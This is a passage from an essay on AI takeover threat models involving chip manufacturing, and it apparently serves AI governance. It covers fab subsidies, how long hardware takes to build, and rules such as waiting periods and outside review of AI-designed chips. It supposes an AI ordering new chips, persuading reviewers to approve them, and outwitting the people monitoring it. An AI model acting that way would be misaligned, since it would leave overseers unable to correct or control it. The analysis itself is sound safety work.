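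Companies also speed things up by designing their own chips. They want to pay Nvidia less, and they know better than any supplier what their models need. Google has done this for more than a decade, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have followed. Until recently, an AI inside OpenAI would have had to invent a reason for the company to manufacture a chip. Now OpenAI has a chip team, a partner in Broadcom and orders at TSMC, so an AI could propose the next version. Having a chip team also gives the company more engineers who understand chips and could spot something odd, unless the company comes to rely on AI to check the designs.

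Each company's speed also puts pressure on the others. If one company lets AI approve its chip designs and saves two months, its rivals have to do the same or sell a worse product. They could all end up with less human oversight even if none of them wanted that. A law requiring every company to keep a human review would stop careful companies from falling behind for that reason.

Governments subsidise chip factories to create jobs, improve security and depend less on Taiwan, and they did so long before the AI boom. According to Gwern, New York State reportedly paid about $1 billion towards the first stage of a $4.6 billion GlobalFoundries plant. In 2022 the US CHIPS and Science Act provided $39 billion for chip factories, and in 2024 China set up a national chip fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion.

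Governments are slow even when they want to speed things up. TSMC received its final CHIPS Act award in November 2024, 27 months after the law passed. Taiwanese builders usually finish a fab in less time than that. An AI that depended on subsidies would have to wait, though one backed by a rich company could do without them.

Subsidies for chip factories have mixed effects on control. A fab in Arizona gives American officials a factory they can inspect directly, but it also gives customers another place to go if Taiwan refuses an order. If the same few companies own all the fabs, a refusal by one of them still matters a great deal. If Rapidus and others succeed, governments would have to coordinate with more companies to stop a chip from being made.

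The same government can try to both promote and restrict the use of its country's technology. In its announcement of the remote-access rule, BIS says that the United States is committed to promoting the worldwide use of American technology as well as protecting it. Officials who are judged on how many chips their country sells will find it hard to stop an order that looks legal and profitable.

### When hardware delays give people time

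Suppose an AI's new chips took 13 months to arrive. If people took about three months to understand what was happening, as long as the Australian government took to hear about the Medicare breach, they would have about ten months left to respond. In that time, a company could cancel the order, or a government could order the foundry to stop. A government that took 49 months to decide would be far too late, even to stop a new fab.

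A rushed design leaves less time to respond. If the chips were ready after two months, they would be running a month before political leaders heard about them. People might still have time to stop a larger order, because a single hot lot (a batch of wafers rushed through the factory) would add little computing power. But that time would not help if the first few chips already let the AI outwit everyone monitoring it.

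Software progress can remove even the time that manufacturing gives people to respond, because an AI could become much more capable on its existing chips while a fab made the new ones. By the time the small group questioned the order, the AI might be better at persuading them to approve it, or might no longer need the new chips.

If a superintelligence could design advanced hardware in weeks, companies and governments would need rules already in place that apply automatically, because agreeing on new ones takes years. Examples include a waiting period that begins when a company files a model's hash, or a requirement that foundries hold any AI-designed chip until engineers outside the customer's company have reviewed it. Auditors would also need time to learn how to enforce these rules. Much of this work could be done while today's fabs and data centres are still under construction, before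 any AI is capable enough to take advantage of the delay.
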